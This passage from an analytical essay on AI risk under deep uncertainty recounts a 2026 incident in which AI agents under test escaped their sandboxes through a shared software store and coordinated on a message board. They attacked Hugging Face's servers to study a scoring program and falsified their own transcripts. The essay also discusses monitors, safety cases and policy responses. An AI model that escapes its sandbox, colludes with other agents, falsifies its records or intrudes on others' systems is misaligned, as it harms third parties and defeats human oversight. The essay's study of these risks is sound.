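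One score above the experts' median is weak evidence against them, since half of all true values should lie above a well-calibrated median. Even ten such scores may be weaker evidence than they seem. All ten would exceed the medians about once in 1,000 times if the questions were independent, but could do so almost half the time if a single cause, such as faster progress everywhere, moved all the scores together. Cooke's method would work better here with questions that do not all depend on the general pace of AI, and with ranges as well as medians.

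### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The event is a useful test of whether anyone had foreseen such a hazard, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and a technical report by OpenAI describe it in detail.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test that gives each agent software with a known flaw, which it has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It kept each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but the agents could install software from a shared store.

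From 8 July, agents used this store to leave messages for one another, and some used it to reach the internet. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, using credentials left exposed online and previously unreported flaws. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded private code.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to calculate any flag without solving the task, but they believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the program made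 no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR's account has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could investigate and could redact non-public information. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

### Which parts people had foreseen

People had already foreseen several of the kinds of behaviour involved in the attack. Cheating on tasks, known as reward hacking, is an old problem in AI models. OpenAI illustrates it with an agent from about a decade ago that collected points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had also designed its sandbox controls to prevent unauthorized network activity, among other risks. By June, GPT-5.6 Sol had already tried to enlist another copy of itself to help hide misbehaviour.

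Published lists also came close to covering a case in which hundreds of agents with unrelated tasks find one another and organize. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) does not include that case, but its examples include agents that assist in large-scale crime and a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Mengesha pointed out that developers' policies had no explicit triggers or response plans for such examples.

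That part surprised even a specialist who already knew about the attack. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, describes five mistaken expectations in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She had thought that a few agents escaped separately, that one agent created several helpers, or that OpenAI had set up a test for groups of agents, but none of these was right. She also expected the agents to be looking for answer keys. She did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to obtain information for the group, or to work so hard at falsifying their own transcripts. Her list of explanations was incomplete even after the event, so it is unlikely that many people had a complete one before it.

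On this evidence, one could call the attack a case of total ignorance. The events of the preceding weeks support a different reading, in which OpenAI knew of the hazard and left it out of its analysis:

- On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in the software store, asking other agents for a missing file.
- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
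- On 27 June, responders to a security alert found that agents in an ExploitGym run were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the store. They took it offline and blocked the known route.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. Agents had a new message board the next day.

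Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on warning signs. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents in early July did not know of the message board or understand its significance.

Harremoës's distinction between personal and communal ignorance fits this case well. The people who saw the board in May at least recognized a gap in their knowledge of the agents. The leaders who let the tests resume in July lacked information their colleagues had, much as the experts who approved MTBE did not know what groundwater chemists knew.

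The level also depends on how precisely one describes the hazard. OpenAI had listed "an agent under test reaches the internet", but probably nobody had listed "700 agents attack a company to study a scoring program". To choose between such descriptions, it helps to ask whether the broader one would have led to the right precaution. Here it would have, so total ignorance does not excuse the failure to prevent the attack, though it may explain why the attack was so large and strange. Stopping the runs in May or June, or giving every agent a separate store, required no knowledge of what the agents would do together.

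OpenAI could also have measured part of the hazard, because some of the data for a statistical estimate existed before anyone looked for it. When OpenAI later searched its records with an improved monitor, it found that forbidden probing and serious unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. It had tuned that monitor using what it knew about the attack, so a search in May would probably have found less.

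### Thresholds, pauses and incident reports

AI developers already use triggers of the kind that adaptive planners recommend. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has promised to add safeguards or hold a model back. This method suits scenario uncertainty because nobody has to predict when a model will reach a threshold.

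Setting a threshold still requires predicting how quickly ability will grow once the trigger is near, and forecasters dispute that rate. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes eight months to build, work has to start when the model has a quarter of that ability. If the ability doubles every eight months, developers can wait until the model has half.

Thresholds also have to mean the same thing to everyone. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that published thresholds differ substantially between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. Mengesha also draws a warning from experiments in which groups pay to avoid a shared disaster. Cooperation collapses when the players do not know where the threshold lies, because each doubts that the others will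 pay enough.

A threshold that governed only releases could not have prevented the July attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

A pause is the most direct response to an unexplained danger, and OpenAI delayed its most advanced training runs after the attack. According to its *Path to Astra*, the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. A pause is most useful when developers use the time to find the cause and build safeguards, and when they state in advance what would let them resume. A developer that pauses also loses ground to its rivals. Mengesha and colleagues note that under Anthropic's current policy, any slowdown depends on competitors taking verifiable measures.

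Incident reports can help one organization list a hazard that surprised another. California has required developers to report serious incidents since January 2026, and a similar law in New York applies from January 2027. The usefulness of such a duty depends heavily on which events it covers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network. OpenAI could not have reported an attack it did not know about, but a duty to report sandbox escapes would have applied in late May.

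A report also has to explain the cause if other developers are to learn from it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says METR wants investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address it. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower inquiries to establish the basic facts.

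### Plans that draw on deep-uncertainty methods

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact, which is difficult when the likelihood is unknown. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Britain's security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. An official needs a probability to apply the second rule to a new AI hazard, but none is available. A high ranking also does not guarantee good preparation. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

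Mengesha and colleagues propose to start from what a government must be able to do. Their method works as follows:

1. They take four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats.
2. For each class they choose three features with two possible values, such as whether anyone intends the harm. This gives eight combinations, and they look for a severe scenario to fit each one.
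3. They list actions a government might need to take, such as containing a model that is in use.
4. They judge whether each action applies in each scenario, whether a government could carry it out in time without special preparation, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects.
5. They apply several decision rules to the ratings. A "no-regret" rule, for example, favours actions that help in many scenarios without serious side effects.

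Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. If the result holds up, governments could start on both without first agreeing on probabilities or on how cautious to be. But when only actions decisive enough to stop a crisis counted, mobilization qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while containing a deployed model ranked first, qualifying in 32 per cent.

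The team had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and calls its ranking tentative. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitute for any of them, which would be an important finding if more raters confirmed it. If a government has a 90 per cent chance of being ready with each of the 12, and the chances are independent, it has a 28 per cent chance of being ready with all of them.

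The grid for cyber threats covers the Hugging Face attack, which was unintended, came from agents at a single developer and went ahead without human approval. The proposal appeared after the attack, so it was not a prediction, but planners who use a grid like this have to consider accidents as well as crimes. The grid has no feature for whether agents cooperate, which is what surprised Cotra. A team that adds this feature now is learning from the event, as adaptive planners intend, but its grid may still lack a feature that matters in the next incident.

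The choice of scenarios can bias the method even though it uses no probabilities. Every scenario counts equally, so the choice determines the weights, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They mention an American set of 15 planning scenarios in which 12 concerned terrorism, and this tilted the resulting list of capabilities towards it.

Mengesha's earlier paper applies robust decision making to coordination. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans for responding to each. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts in the plans, and companies might have to post bonds that they lose if they fail to act. This addresses a weakness in the July case. If OpenAI had filed a plan to stop any run in which an agent reached the internet, the on-call staff in June would have had a rule to follow.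 The scheme would help less with scenarios missing from the library, although a plan with a broad trigger could cover many of them.

Xavier proposes adaptive regulation for public bodies that use AI. These bodies would monitor what models can do, tighten controls when predefined triggers occur, and review their rules on a fixed cycle, perhaps every three or six months. If time horizons double every four months, they grow by about two thirds between quarterly reviews and almost triple between half-yearly ones. OpenAI's agents went from their first note to the attack on Hugging Face in two months. The triggers therefore matter more than the scheduled reviews. Xavier concedes that he has not tested the framework empirically.

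Such proposals depart from the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties whose probability and impact nobody can calculate. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to estimate how likely harm is under intended use and foreseeable misuse. The July attack does not fit easily into either category because it arose in an internal test with no customer and no human attacker.

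None of the 2026 proposals has yet been tested in a crisis. Their best support comes from other fields, such as flood defence, where planners usually have decades to notice that an assumption is failing.

### What a safety case can claim

The author of a safety case has to separate claims that evidence supports from assumptions that the reader must accept. Barrett and colleagues sort the possibilities by whether the system exists and whether people can observe and test it:

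- If people can test the system thoroughly, they can check the answer itself.
- If it exists but behaves in too many ways to test, they can check part of the answer and must state the remaining doubt.
- If it does not exist yet but is of a known kind, they can judge whether the argument is reasonable in the light of earlier systems and accepted theory.
- If nothing like it has ever existed, they can only review the quality of the reasoning.

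They placed a fictional robot maker, which wants an AI agent to write its code, in the third group. They placed the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the fourth. The book argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Barrett and colleagues suggest redesigning a decision to make better evidence possible, for instance by deploying a system gradually. This is good advice for the robot maker, but it works for superintelligence only if the early steps are safe, which is disputed.

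The groups do not match the levels of uncertainty exactly, but they help show what an author can claim at each level. At the statistical level, she can give a failure rate with an interval for the conditions tested, but she has to assume that the model behaves the same way in use. At the scenario level, she can claim that the safeguards hold in each listed scenario. She has to assume that the list covers the important cases, and she has no basis for an overall probability of safety.

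Under recognized ignorance, an analyst can make claims about the safeguards but not about the danger. She might show, for example, that staff can shut the system down within a minute, while assuming that they would notice the danger in time. Under total ignorance, she can make no claim about any particular hazard. She can report who searched for missing hazards and how, but readers should not take that search as evidence that none remain.

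Every safety case also relies on simplifications. Barrett and colleagues call a simplification that is true enough for its purpose a "felicitous falsehood" and want authors to list theirs. One such simplification, that agents in separate sandboxes act independently, failed in July. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out on its own. The chance that at least one finds it is about 70 per cent, whether or not the agents can communicate. The expected number of escapes is 1.2 if they cannot communicate, but about 840 if the first to escape can tell the others how. Tests on single agents would give the same 1 in 1,000 in both situations.

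Monitoring also relies on the assumption that the records are accurate. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had made it look as though it ran one command while it ran another. These cases were small and fairly obvious. A safety case that relies on transcripts now needs evidence that agents cannot alter them. A year earlier, its author might have taken this for granted.

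### Where the hazards belong

Cooke and other Bayesians would give each of these hazards a probability instead of a level. The July attack gives them a good argument. In June, forecasters could have estimated the probability that an AI agent under test would break into another company's systems before the end of the year. They would not have needed to imagine the message board or the agents' interest in the scorer, because a question about an outcome can cover many mechanisms, including some that nobody has thought of.

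Forecasters can disagree about a probability and still recommend the same action. If isolating every agent would prevent an intrusion that costs 50 times as much as the isolation, a forecaster who puts the chance of an intrusion at 5 per cent and another who puts it at 60 per cent would both recommend isolation. A planner who refuses to give any number may be less useful to the decision-maker.

The argument is strongest for events that people can define and check soon. In late August 2026, Cotra wrote that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Forecasters could score a version of this prediction if someone first specified what would count as finding such an operation. There are no past cases for testing experts' predictions about how AI far more capable than people would behave, and their probabilities would mostly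 reflect which theory each expert believes. A Good–Turing estimate could even give the probability that the next incident will involve a hazard nobody has named, but it assumes that the process behind the incidents stays the same, and developers replace their models every few months.

The levels in the table describe what analysts can now say about each link. Bayesians could add a column of probabilities, which would often be worth doing for the rows at the scenario level.

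| Hazard link | Level | Reason | Evidence that would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: what a tested model can do | Statistical, within the test conditions | Researchers can repeat the trials | Tests under real conditions would extend the estimate; a model that recognizes tests would undermine it |
| Misuse: how many people try | Scenario | Few past cases, mostly from before such models existed | Consistent counts of blocked attempts from developers and security services |
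| AI speeding up AI research | Scenario | Known mechanism, but no agreed odds or common definition | Measurements of how much faster whole projects go, and of which work AI does not speed up |
| Agents escaping from a test environment | Statistical for monitored set-ups; scenario for new ones | Developers can count attempts in their records | Regular counts from several developers, with records that agents cannot alter |
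| Agents cooperating against their developer's wishes | Scenario | One well-documented case, with causes still uncertain | Experiments that vary training and the means of communication; independent investigations of further incidents |
| Agents running a hidden operation inside an AI company | Scenario | People can describe the steps, but no documented case exists | Independent searches of companies' systems; a detected attempt |
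| Behaviour of AI far more capable than people | Recognized ignorance | No such system exists and the theories conflict | A theory that correctly predicts how each new generation of models behaves |
| Hazards that nobody has named | Total ignorance | Nobody can describe them | An incident, an odd reading or a new question, after which the hazard gets its own row |
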